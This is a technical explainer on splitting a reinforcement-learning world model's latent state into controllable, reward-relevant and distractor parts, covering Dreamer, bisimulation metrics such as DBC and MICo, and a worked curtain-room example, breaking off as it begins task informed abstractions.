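# Splitting a world model's latent state into controllable, reward-relevant and distractor parts

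## Latent states, controllability and reward relevance

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some agents also learn a world model, a simulator that they use to predict the effects of their actions. The world model summarises the agent's observations in a vector of internal variables, called the latent state, and predicts how that vector will change. When the observations are camera images, much of what they show is irrelevant to the task, and a latent state that summarises them faithfully will include details such as passing cars and moving leaves.

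Several research groups have tried to sort the content of a world model's latent state by whether the agent can influence it and whether it affects reward. Such a division of the latent state is a partition, and each part is a block. The methods that follow (bisimulation, task informed abstractions, denoised MDPs, separation by controllability alone, IFactor and CausalDreamer) differ on which of these two properties matters and how training should enforce the division. Knowing what each block holds may not show what the agent responds to, because the blocks may only reflect the training objective that produced them.

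### Markov decision processes and world models

The usual formal description of the agent's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the agent receives a number, the reward $r_t$. "Markov" means that the present state and action settle these probabilities, so nothing earlier matters. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1:

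$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A robot with a camera receives an observation $o_t$, not the state itself, and a single image can leave out things that matter, such as how fast a leg is swinging. The latent state therefore has to carry information forward from earlier images. The world model has four learned components. An encoder computes the current latent state from the new image and the previous latent state and action. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, without any image. A reward model predicts the reward from the latent state, and a decoder turns the latent state back into an image.

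### How Dreamer learns

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, combined these components in an agent named Dreamer, from which several of the partition methods start. Its world model maximises one objective over recorded experience. With $s_t$ now standing for the latent state, $p$ for the encoder and $q$ for the components that predict, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big[\ln q(o_t\mid s_t)+\ln q(r_t\mid s_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)\,\big\|\,q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

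The image reconstruction term $\ln q(o_t\mid s_t)$ is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from the latent state. The term $\ln q(r_t\mid s_t)$ does the same for reward. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the latent state that the encoder computes after the image arrives with the one that the transition model predicted beforehand, so it penalises information in the image that the transition model could not predict. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty.

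Dreamer then trains its policy without interacting with the environment. Starting from a latent state of a recorded sequence, the policy chooses an action, the transition model predicts the next latent state, and the reward model predicts the reward. This repeats for 15 steps, and a value model estimates the return beyond that horizon. Because every step is a differentiable neural network, Dreamer can compute how a small change in the policy would alter the predicted return, and it adjusts the policy to increase that return. The decoder only provides a training signal for the latent state, and imagined rollouts contain no images. The policy's only input is therefore the latent state, both in imagination and when it acts in the environment.

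DreamerV3, the third version of the agent, keeps this scheme with some changes. Its latent state has a deterministic part, which carries history, and a random part, which the encoder infers from the current image. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the 2023 paper on DreamerV3, splits the KL term in two. The first term, with weight 1, trains the prediction to match the encoder's output. The second, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce outputs that are easier to predict. Neither term affects training when it is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so the encoder can keep a small amount of unpredictable information without penalty. The original Dreamer had a single KL term with a threshold of 3 nats.

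Since only reward counts, an agent could learn its latent state by predicting reward, without reconstructing images. Hafner and colleagues (2019) tested this and found that reconstruction gave the best performance in most cases on their tasks, while reward prediction alone was not sufficient. They argue that reward prediction would in principle be enough with a large and varied dataset, but real datasets are finite and rewards are often sparse. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what reward prediction can miss. The position of a humanoid's centre of mass can suffice to predict a reward for moving forward, but the agent may need the full pose of the body to know which joint to move next. The paper concludes that reconstruction captures too much information and reward prediction too little.

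### Why reconstruction stores the background

The reason is that maximising $\ln q(o_t\mid s_t)$ amounts to minimising the sum of squared errors over all pixel values when the decoder outputs a Gaussian distribution of fixed variance, a common choice. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 of these values, all weighted equally. *StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) calls the result reconstruction bias, meaning that the training signal grows with the area something covers in the image, regardless of its importance for the dynamics. A large moving background can therefore influence the encoder more than a thin leg does.

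Fu and colleagues tested how distractors affect an agent by training Dreamer on two versions of Cheetah Run, one with a plain background and one with natural video behind the cheetah. In this DeepMind Control Suite task, a simulated two-legged cheetah has to run, and the maximum return is 1,000 per episode. They used world models of 0.5, 1 and 2 times the original size. On the plain background, model size made only a marginal difference to returns, so even the smallest model had enough capacity for the task. With video, returns were much lower at every size but rose steadily as the model grew.

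The cheetah and its task were the same in both versions, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the extra capacity went into representing the background. A separate table in the same paper shows that Dreamer scored 876.3 with the plain background and 325.7 when driving videos in the background replaced 83% of the pixels.

However, returns are only indirect evidence of what the latent state stores. A busy picture also makes the cheetah harder to find, and a larger network might simply be better at finding it. Two further results from Fu and colleagues are evidence against this being the full explanation. Dreamer's reconstructions reproduced the background but missed parts of the agent's outline. Dreamer also still reached a return of 754.9 when the researchers replaced the videos with white noise, which clutters the picture too. A plausible explanation is that the videos can be compressed and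 white noise can't. A few latent variables can account for thousands of pixels of a driving scene, but white noise has no short code, so the encoder gains little by trying to store it.

More recently, Zhang and colleagues examined the latent state directly. They built NoisyShape, an environment without reward in which a geometric shape appears in front of random video backgrounds. The agent's actions change the shape's form, size and colour, while its position jumps at random at every step. They then trained probes, small models that predict a given property from the latent state. In DreamerV3, the probes recovered the shape's position with almost no error, although position is useless for predicting anything that follows. Information about the shape's form, which the model does need for prediction, faded during 15 steps of imagination. This fits the compressibility account, since two coordinates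 determine where a whole patch of pixels goes. It also shows that the KL penalty on unpredictable information does not reliably keep it out of the latent state.

In *Segment to Focus* (2026), the training loss also determined whether the model kept the background. The paper examines latent action models, which infer the actions behind recorded video. A model with the ordinary reconstruction loss reproduced a moving distractor video, including camera shake, with pixel accuracy. When the researchers restricted the loss to a mask around the agent, the agent stayed sharp and the rest of the predicted picture became a blurred texture. For control, *TaskSense* (2026) reports that filtering out irrelevant content before encoding beat DreamerV3 on every task it tested with distracting natural backgrounds.

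### Two questions, four kinds of information

A mask works when someone already knows which pixels matter. A more general method needs a criterion for deciding what matters. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) classifies information by whether the agent can control it and whether it is relevant to reward.

A variable is controllable if the agent's actions influence it, either directly or through other variables. When a robot arm pushes a block, the arm is one-step controllable because the last action changes it directly, and the block is controllable through the arm. A variable is exogenous if neither the agent's actions nor any controllable variables influence it.

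Something is reward-relevant if it has a causal path to present or future reward. This is a stronger condition than being reward-correlated, which requires only a statistical association. For example, a warning lamp that lights up whenever a machine stops earning is reward-correlated but not reward-relevant, because unscrewing the bulb does not restart the machine.

Together, the two questions divide information into four kinds. Wang and colleagues built a robot environment with all four. A robot arm at a desk in front of a large television has to press a button that turns the picture green. The greener the picture, the more reward the agent earns.

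- The arm, the button and the green hue of the television are controllable and reward-relevant.
- Loose blocks on the desk are controllable but irrelevant to reward.
- The programme on the television is beyond the agent's control but reward-relevant, because some scenes contain more green than others.
- Flickering lights and a shaking camera are neither controllable nor reward-relevant.

Whether something is reward-relevant depends on the task as much as on the object. In the control suite, a video behind the cheetah is normally irrelevant to reward. In one variant, Wang and colleagues let the brightness of a background patch disturb the speed sensor that determines the cheetah's reward, which made the same video reward-relevant. Zhang and colleagues add a third question, whether something can be predicted at all from past states and actions. The jumping position in NoisyShape can't be, but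 a passing cloud may be.

A distractor is information in the observation that an agent can ignore without lowering the best return it could achieve. Anything without a causal path to reward is a distractor. Information the agent cannot control may still matter. A sailor cannot change the wind but must account for it, because it moves the boat. Wang and colleagues therefore set two conditions under which an agent can safely ignore something uncontrollable. It must not influence the controllable variables, and it must contribute to reward only as a separate additive term. A term that is the same whatever the agent does cannot change which action is best.

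### The curtain room

Wang and colleagues open their paper with a scene that contains one example of each kind of information. Someone wakes up and wants as much sunlight as possible. Opening the curtain lets in light and scares away a bird, the day happens to be sunny, and a plane crosses the sky far off. Adding some numbers, which are not from the paper, turns the scene into an MDP small enough to solve by hand and to test every method on.

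The room has four variables, each 0 or 1. $c$ is 1 when the curtain is open, $w$ is 1 when the weather is sunny, $b$ is 1 when the bird is present, and $p$ is 1 when the plane is in view. At each step the agent chooses "open" or "close". The camera image shows all four variables, even when the curtain is closed.

| Variable | How its next value arises | Controllable | Reward-relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
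| Curtain $c$ | The action sets it | Yes | Yes |
| Weather $w$ | It stays the same with probability 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Bird $b$ | After "open" it is absent with probability 0.8; after "close" it is present | Yes | No |
| Plane $p$ | It moves on its own | No | No |

The reward depends on the current state, and there are two versions of it:

- Version A: $r = c + w$
- Version B: $r = c\,w - 0.4\,c$

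In version A, the agent earns one point for sunlight and one for an open curtain, independently. In version B, it earns a point for an open curtain only when the sun shines, and it always loses 0.4 points when the curtain is open, for example because heat escapes through the glass.

The action with the highest expected reward at the next step is optimal for any discount factor, because an action has no effect on later rewards. The current action determines the next curtain position, but the following action overwrites it. The current action also affects the bird, but the bird never affects reward.

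In version A, opening the curtain adds 1 to the next reward whatever the weather, so the optimal policy is always to open it. This policy earns an average of 1.5 per step in the long run, with 1 from opening and 0.5 from the weather, which is sunny half the time. The policy doesn't depend on any variable, not even the curtain's current position.

In version B, an open curtain yields 0.6 in sun and −0.4 otherwise. If it is sunny now, the expected next reward from opening is

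$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times (-0.4) = 0.50$$

If it is cloudy now, the expected next reward from opening is

$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times (-0.4) = -0.30$$

Closing yields 0 in either case. The optimal policy is to open only if it is sunny, so it depends only on the weather. Half of all steps are sunny, so this policy earns 0.25 a step on average. Always opening earns $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.10$, which is the most an agent can earn without knowing the weather. Knowing the weather is therefore worth 0.15 a step.

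Every entry in the table is the same for versions A and B, and the weather is uncontrollable and reward-relevant in both. In version A, the weather's contribution to reward is added to the curtain's, as Wang and colleagues require of something an agent can ignore, so the weather is a distractor. In version B, the weather's contribution multiplies the curtain's, so the weather is the only thing worth observing.

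The bird shows how reward correlation can mislead. If the agent collects data in version A by acting at random, the bird is absent only when the last action was "open", so the curtain is open and the average reward is 1.5. When the bird is present, the curtain is open only one time in six, and the average reward is about 0.67. The bird predicts reward quite well, even though removing it by hand would not change the reward. If the agent always opens the curtain, the association vanishes. Whether a variable correlates with reward can therefore depend on the policy that gathered the data.

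Dreamer is the baseline for this room. Wang and colleagues class it among the methods that keep all four kinds of information, because a single latent state has to account for everything in the image. The KL penalty would hardly interfere, because an efficient code for the new information in each image would fit within the original Dreamer's allowance of 3 nats. Under "always open", a new image adds at most about 1.5 nats to what the previous state and the action already determine (0.33 from the weather, 0.50 from the bird and no more than 0.69 from the plane). Dreamer should therefore learn one undivided latent state that contains the curtain, the weather, the bird and the plane.

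### Three tests of a partition

There are at least three ways to judge how well a method divides that latent state into blocks, and the curtain room example shows that they can give different answers.

Recovery means that the blocks match the true factors. The match need not be exact, since a model could store "closed" as 1 and "open" as 0 without losing information. The usual standard is blockwise identifiability, which means that the data determine each block up to an invertible relabelling inside it, with no mixing between blocks. Leakage is information that appears in a block to which the partition does not assign it. Researchers often look for leakage with probes, but the results can be misleading. If the agent acts at random, a probe that reads only the bird can predict the curtain's position correctly 90% of the time, because the same action drives both. A block that stores only the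 bird would then appear to leak information about the curtain.

A latent state is sufficient for control if some policy that reads only the retained blocks is optimal. In version A even an empty latent state is sufficient, because "always open" requires no information. In version B a latent state is sufficient if and only if it includes the weather. Dreamer's undivided latent state is sufficient in both versions, so sufficiency alone cannot show that a method has removed distractors. Common training signals do not guarantee sufficiency. Zhang and colleagues summarise a theoretical analysis by Rakelly and colleagues, who found that representations trained only to infer the agent's action from successive states can discard information that the task requires.

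A latent state that is sufficient for the finished policy may still lack information needed to learn it. An agent that plans in imagination needs the curtain in its world model to learn that opening it earns reward, even though the resulting policy does not depend on the curtain. In version A, an empty latent state would allow optimal behaviour, but the agent could not discover that behaviour through imagined rollouts.

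Policy dependence is the set of variables whose change, with all else held fixed, changes the agent's action. In a simulator, one can measure it directly by switching the weather, for example, while leaving the curtain, bird and plane alone, then rendering the new image and seeing whether the agent acts differently. For the optimal policy, the set is empty in version A and contains only the weather in version B.

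A partition can recover the true factors perfectly and still be a poor guide to which variables belong to this set. Suppose a partition puts each of the four variables in its own, correctly labelled block. The curtain is in the controllable, reward-relevant block in both versions, although neither optimal policy depends on it. In version B, the only variable that changes the optimal action is in a block labelled uncontrollable. A trained agent's behaviour may match the labels even less, because training can leave it with a habit of reacting to the plane. A correct or sufficient partition does not rule out this habit when the policy reads the whole latent state.

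## Bisimulation: grouping states by reward and what follows

Bisimulation groups whole states, while the other methods sort variables into blocks. Two states belong in the same group if they give the same rewards and lead to the same groups under every action. Differences between states in a group never affect reward, whatever the agent does, so the agent can ignore them. The groups don't have labels like "controllable" or "exogenous", and a distractor in this literature is whatever the grouping ignores.

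### Exact bisimulation

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on concurrent processes, in which two states count as equivalent if each can match every transition of the other. Givan, Dean and Greig carried it over to MDPs in 2003 by adding rewards. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2004, online since 2012), restate their definition. An equivalence relation on states is a bisimulation if any two equivalent states $s$ and $s'$ satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $C$,

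$$r(s,a)=r(s',a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(C\mid s,a)=P(C\mid s',a)$$

Here $P(C\mid s,a)$ is the total probability of moving to any state in $C$. More than one relation can meet these conditions. For example, they hold trivially if every state is in its own group. The useful relation is the coarsest one, which merges as many states as possible.

Partition refinement finds this relation step by step. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapted such an algorithm from automata minimisation. In the version for bisimulation, all states start in a single group. The algorithm splits a group whenever two of its members differ in reward or in their probability of reaching some group, and it stops when no group needs splitting. It takes two rounds to group the sixteen states of the curtain room.

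| Step | Version A: $r=c+w$ | Version B: $r=cw-0.4c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One group of 16 states | One group of 16 states |
| Split by reward | 0 (closed, cloudy); 1 (open and cloudy, or closed and sunny); 2 (open, sunny) | 0 (closed, any weather); −0.4 (open, cloudy); 0.6 (open, sunny) |
| Split by transitions | Four groups, one for each pair $(c,w)$ | Four groups, one for each pair $(c,w)$ |

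In version A, an open curtain under cloud and a closed curtain in sunshine both give a reward of 1, so they start in the same group. The action "open" then separates them, because the sunny state has a 0.9 chance of reaching the group with reward 2 and the cloudy state has a 0.1 chance. In version B, the same action splits the states with a closed curtain, which have a 0.9 or 0.1 chance of reaching the group with reward 0.6, depending on the weather. Each final group holds four states that differ only in the bird and the plane. No further split is possible, because the next curtain position and the next weather depend only on the action and the current weather.

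In both versions, bisimulation therefore drops the bird and the plane and keeps the curtain and the weather. Yet the best policy in version A is always to open the curtain, which doesn't require knowing the curtain's state or the weather. Bisimulation keeps them because it preserves the rewards of every sequence of actions. A coarser grouping that preserved only the best action would merge all sixteen states. The curtain is still useful for learning in imagination, but the weather in version A is a distractor.

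The four groups line up with two variables partly by luck. Suppose two identical lamps flicker at random and each lit lamp earns one point. The states "only the left lamp is lit" and "only the right lamp is lit" are bisimilar, so they merge into a group that means "one lamp is lit", and the result has no separate block for either lamp.

### From groups to distances

Exact equality is too strict when probabilities come from data. Ferns and colleagues give an example in which one state pays a small reward and two other states can lead to it. If their chances of reaching it differ at all, bisimulation separates them, however small the reward. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance, the bisimulation metric, which is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar and grows smoothly as they diverge. With the weights in *MICo*, by Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), the metric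 is

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big[\,|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big]$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance between the two distributions of next states. We can turn the first distribution into the second by moving probability between states. Moving an amount $m$ from state $u$ to state $v$ adds $m \, d(u,v)$ to a total, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any set of moves can achieve.

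The distance between next-state distributions is computed from bisimulation distances, so $d$ appears on both sides of the formula. One can solve for $d$ by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the distances converge to a unique solution.

Take version A with $\gamma=0.99$, and compare a sunny state with a cloudy one that has the same curtain position. Their rewards differ by 1, so the first round gives a distance of 1. After either action, the next state is sunny with probability 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so the plan has to ship 0.8 units of probability from sun to cloud. The second round gives $1+0.99\times0.8\times1=1.79$, and later rounds converge to

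$$\frac{1}{1-0.99\times0.8}=4.81$$

Two states that differ only in the curtain are at distance 1, because the next action overwrites the curtain and their futures coincide. Two states that differ only in the bird or the plane are at distance 0. A difference in the weather adds nearly five times as much distance as a difference in the curtain, even though no agent in this version of the room needs to know the weather.

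The metric is useful because it limits how much states can differ in value. If $V^*(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under an optimal policy, then

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le d(s,s')$$

The optimal values of two states can differ because their immediate rewards differ or because their next states have different values. The first difference is the reward term in the formula. The second can't exceed the shipping cost, because moving a unit of probability from $u$ to $v$ changes the expected value by at most $d(u,v)$. In version A the bound is exact, and sunny states are worth 4.81 more than cloudy ones. In version B it is loose: with the curtain closed, a sunny and a cloudy state are 3.81 apart, but their optimal values differ by only 2.38. This is because the metric uses the action that separates the two states most, which is always "open", while an optimal agent closes the curtain when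 it is cloudy.

These distances barely constrain how a latent state should store the information. In version A, a single number can reproduce all of them. If "closed, cloudy" is at 0 on a line, "open, cloudy" at 1, "closed, sunny" at 4.81 and "open, sunny" at 5.81, the gap between any two groups equals their bisimulation distance. This number combines the curtain and the weather, so neither has its own coordinate. The recovery test for blocks can't be applied here, even though the representation contains everything the agent needs.

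### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Computing the exact metric requires a list of states and their transition probabilities. Castro and colleagues estimate that the practical cost grows with the fifth power of the number of states, which rules out camera images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead trained an encoder so that distances between latent vectors approximate bisimulation distances. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats these steps:

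1. The encoder turns a stack of recent frames into a vector $z$ of 50 numbers. There is no decoder.
2. The policy reads $z$ and chooses an action, and the agent stores the resulting transition and reward.
3. The algorithm draws a batch of 128 stored transitions and pairs each one with another from a shuffled copy of the batch.
4. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates the policy. Its critic networks estimate the return of each action, and its policy learns to prefer actions with high estimates while keeping some randomness.
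5. The encoder takes a step that reduces the bisimulation loss.
6. A dynamics model $\hat P$ learns to predict the next latent vector from the current one and the action.

For a pair of transitions $i$ and $j$, the bisimulation loss is

$$J=\Big(\|z_i-z_j\|_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid \bar z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot\mid \bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2$$

The first term is the L1 distance between the two latent vectors, the sum of the absolute differences of their coordinates. The other two terms form the target, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next latent vectors. The bars mark vectors that the update treats as constants, so training moves the current distance towards the target and not the reverse. $W_2$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula when both predictions are Gaussian. If two images show a cheetah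 in the same pose in front of different videos, their rewards and futures should match. The target is then close to zero, and the encoder learns to map the images to nearby points.

DBC uses its dynamics model only to compute this loss, not to generate rollouts as Dreamer does. The critic's gradients also reach the encoder, so the latent state depends on both this loss and the critic's.

The loss compares next states under the actions the agent happened to take, so it can push bisimilar states apart. If the agent in the curtain room acts at random, two bisimilar states that differ only in the bird will have different recorded actions half of the time. When they do, their predicted next states differ in the curtain. The average target is therefore above zero, and the encoder can reduce its loss by keeping the two states apart. The problem shrinks as the policy becomes more consistent.

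### How DBC handled distractors

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested DBC on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten training runs per method. The background was plain, a set of coloured circles that drifted like gas particles, or a natural video from the Kinetics dataset. The baselines included SLAC, which learns a latent dynamics model by reconstruction, and two versions of DBC with the same architecture but a different loss. One replaced the bisimulation loss with reconstruction, and the other used a contrastive loss, which trains the latent state to distinguish the true future from other samples.

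SLAC generally did best on plain backgrounds. DBC's learning curves changed little when the circles appeared, while those of other methods began to fall. With natural video, DBC was substantially ahead. Two of the baselines differed from DBC only in their loss, so the architecture can't explain the whole advantage.

An encoder trained with the circles still worked when natural video replaced them. The researchers also froze an encoder trained on a walking task and trained new policies on it for standing and running. They prove that an exact bisimulation representation contains all the causal ancestors of reward, called reward-relevant variables in this report. A new task needs no other information if its reward depends only on these variables. The walking encoder would be little use for picking up objects, because objects do not affect the reward for walking.

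The second setting was a motorway in CARLA, a driving simulator with realistic images. The car had to drive as far as possible in 1,000 steps among 20 other vehicles, and its reward was progress along the road minus penalties for collisions and steering. Five roof cameras supplied a 300-degree view. After 100,000 training steps, the average distance over 100 episodes was 179.0 metres for DBC, 123.2 for SAC on raw pixels and 106.7 for DeepMDP, a method that learns latent dynamics and rewards. DeepMDP had the lowest crash intensity, at 1,958, compared with 2,673 for DBC and 4,604 for SAC. The learning curves came from only three training runs.

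Later results were less favourable to DBC. Castro and colleagues evaluated it on twelve control tasks and found that replacing its bisimulation loss with their own raised its performance only to the level of SAC. This suggests the original loss had been hurting the agent's performance.

The theory is also unlikely to give a useful guarantee for these experiments. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that merging states within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other changes optimal values by at most $2\epsilon/((1-\gamma)(1-c))$, where $c$ is the weight of the transition term in their metric. With $\gamma$ and $c$ both at 0.99, this bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only for $\epsilon$ below 0.005. A trained neural network is unlikely to match distances that closely for every pair of images.

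### What an on-policy metric loses

The exact metric takes a maximum over all actions, which is impractical when an action is a set of joint torques. DBC follows a 2020 proposal by Pablo Samuel Castro and compares states only under the agent's current policy $\pi$:

$$d_\pi(s,s')=|r^\pi_s-r^\pi_{s'}|+\gamma\,W_{d_\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid s),P^\pi(\cdot\mid s')\big)$$

Here $r^\pi$ and $P^\pi$ are averages over the actions the policy might choose. This on-policy metric also bounds the difference in value between two states, but only when value means the return under the current policy. Two states at distance zero have the same expected return under that policy, but their best actions may still differ.

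Suppose an agent in version B always closes the curtain. From then on its reward is 0 at every step, whether the weather is sunny or cloudy. The on-policy distance between a sunny and a cloudy state with the curtain closed is therefore 0, while the exact metric gives 3.81. An encoder that matched the on-policy metric would discard the weather information, which is the only variable the optimal policy depends on. Exploration increases this distance in proportion to its frequency, so if the agent opens the curtain at random one time in twenty, the distance is 0.19, a twentieth of the exact value.

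The target also moves during training, because each policy has its own metric. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove convergence to the optimal policy's metric, assuming the policy improves continuously. They note that distances need not grow steadily during training, so the standard argument for the exact metric does not apply. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, consider the assumption of continuous improvement too strong. The policy acts on the encoder's output, so it may stop improving if the encoder has merged states that require different actions. They also point out that existing proofs that a unique metric exists do not cover DBC's loss, which uses $W_2$ instead of $W_1$, measures latent distance in two different ways, and relies on a learned dynamics model.

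### Collapse under sparse or constant reward

In the version B example, the agent loses information because its policy makes the reward constant. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong show that this is a general weakness. The largest on-policy distance between any two states satisfies

$$\max_{s,s'} d_\pi(s,s')\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,s'}|r^\pi_s-r^\pi_{s'}|$$

If an agent hasn't yet found a sparse reward, every reward difference is 0 and so is every distance. An encoder that matches these distances maps all images to a single point, and a policy that reads only this point can't use the images to search for the reward. The exact metric avoids this problem in principle because its maximum includes actions that the current policy never takes, but no method can learn from rewards that are missing from its data.

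The opposite failure, explosion, occurs when the dynamics model predicts latent vectors that are farther apart than those the encoder produces. This increases the target distances, and because the encoder is trained to match them, the distances between its latent vectors keep growing. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent this by limiting the length of latent vectors to half the maximum distance that theory allows. To prevent collapse, they add an intrinsic reward for reaching states that the dynamics model predicted badly, and an inverse dynamics loss, which trains the encoder to produce latent states from which the action between one state and the next can be predicted.

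They tested these repairs on Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the range of rewarded angles cut to 1% of its usual size. DBC struggled even without distractors, while plain SAC solved the task. When they appended random numbers to the state as distractors, SAC failed too, but the repaired method with intrinsic rewards still succeeded. The repaired method also learned a sparse-reward task from the control suite with video backgrounds, on which DBC made no progress.

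The inverse dynamics loss prevents collapse by preserving information about the agent's actions, whether or not they affect reward. In the curtain room, it would keep the curtain, because the curtain's next position reveals the action, but it would not help preserve the weather. In version B, the latent state would no longer be a single point, but it could still lack the one variable the agent needs.

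### MICo and the revised reward gap

Castro and colleagues had other faults in mind when they designed MICo (matching under independent couplings). The exact metric is expensive, its estimates from samples are biased, and it provides no value bound for policies that are not optimal. MICo is an on-policy distance that avoids the search for the cheapest shipping plan. It draws the two next states independently and averages the distance between them:

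$$U^\pi(s,s')=|r^\pi_s-r^\pi_{s'}|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^\pi(s_{\text{next}},s'_{\text{next}})\big]$$

An agent can learn this average from recorded transitions the same way it learns values, without a dynamics model. However, a state can be at a positive distance from itself, because two independent draws from the same distribution may differ. In version A under "always open", the MICo distance between sunny and cloudy is 51.4, and the distance from sunny to itself is 48.6.

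Castro and colleagues subtract these self-distances, and the remainder determines how far apart the latent vectors lie. For sun and cloud, the remainder is 2.7, less than the 4.81 difference in their values, so this reduced distance violates the value bound. They prove that such violations can occur, but in randomly generated MDPs the reduced distance was on average still larger than the difference in values. Adding the MICo loss improved five agents across 60 Atari games.

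MICo does not solve the problem of constant reward. If all rewards are equal, zero distance everywhere satisfies its equation, just as it satisfies DBC's. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related case in which average rewards are equal but individual rewards are not. In its example, the policy chooses between two actions in each of two states. One action gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, but the action that gives 1 is different in each state. Both states have an average reward of 1/2, and the on-policy distance between them is 0.

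Their revised metric changes the reward gap from the difference between the averages to the average difference between individual rewards:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[r(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}[r(s',a')]\big|\;\longrightarrow\;\mathbb{E}\,\big|r(s,a)-r(s',a')\big|$$

In the example, the new gap is 1/2, so the two states no longer merge. But the same formula also gives a gap of 1/2 between either state and itself, because two independently drawn actions can lead to different rewards. The gap therefore reflects how much rewards vary within a state as well as how the states differ. The new formula doesn't change the reward gap in the curtain room, because reward there depends only on the state.

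The other revision concerns the weight of future differences relative to immediate reward, which earlier metrics fix, usually through $\gamma$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead multiply the reward gap by $1-c$ and the next-state distance by $c$, and train $c$ together with the encoder. When they used MICo's distance function, $c$ rose until it levelled off in all nine tasks. When they used the distance function from SimSR, a related method based on the cosine of the angle between latent vectors, $c$ rose in some tasks and fell in others. Training adjusts $c$ to reduce the error in matching distances, which does not guarantee that the distances become more useful for control.

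The measured gains were still large. Adding either the original MICo loss or the original SimSR loss to DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from randomly shifted images, lowered its score in seven of nine control tasks. The revised MICo loss raised it in eight tasks and the revised SimSR loss in all nine. On the Reacher Hard task, the revision raised MICo's score from 307 to 963, compared with 572 for DrQ-v2 alone. These results rest on three training runs per method, and the DrQ-v2 scores came from an earlier paper. The tasks had their default backgrounds, so the results are evidence of faster learning but do not show that the revised metric ignores distractors any better.

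More recently, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with missing rewards directly by replacing the observed reward with a random draw from a learned Gaussian prediction. The spread of this prediction has a fixed minimum, so expected distances stay above zero even where every reward is zero. The predictor also learns from rewards summed over several steps, which helps when a reward is only a few steps away.

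When no reward is within reach, however, the remaining distance between states comes from noise, which separates all states equally. If the agent always closes the curtain in version B, noise would separate two states that differ only in the plane as strongly as two that differ in whether there is sun or cloud. The agent's data can show the difference between these cases only if it sometimes opens the curtain. Liang and colleagues therefore pair the metric with an exploration bonus, which rewards the agent for moving away from the average of the states in its recent training data.

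## Task informed abstractions: separating what correlates with reward

DBC has no decoder, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the background. Task informed abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps Dreamer's image reconstruction but models the background separately. It trains a task model and a distractor model, two world models that reconstruct each image together. Training discourages the distractor model from storing anything that predicts reward. Once the distractor model can reconstruct the cars driving past behind the cheetah, storing them in the task model too does little to improve the reconstruction. The policy receives only the task model's latent state.

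### Four assumptions

Fu and colleagues call their version of the decision problem a Task Informed MDP. Its latent state has two blocks, $s^+$ for the task and $s^-$ for distractors, and it makes four assumptions:

1. Both blocks contribute to the image: $o_t=f(s_t^+,s_t^-)$.
2. The task block alone determines reward: $r_t=r(s_t^+)$.
3. The distractor block contains no information about reward: $\mathrm{MI}(r_t;s_t^-)=0$.
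4. Neither block influences the other: $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)=p(s_{t+1}^+\mid s_t^+,a_t)\,p(s_{t+1}^-\mid s_t^-,a_t)$.

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. The third assumption is therefore about what correlates with reward, while the second is about what determines it. For example, a warning lamp that lights up when a machine stops earning reward could be in the distractor block under the second assumption, but not under the third.

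The action appears in both factors of the fourth assumption, so the distractor block may contain things the agent controls. TIA sorts information only by its association with reward. Fu and colleagues concede that the fourth assumption may be too strong, since a distractor that collides with the target object affects the task. In practice, they expect the task model to capture such a distractor, while the distractor model can still capture one that only passes in front of the target.

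### Two models and one image

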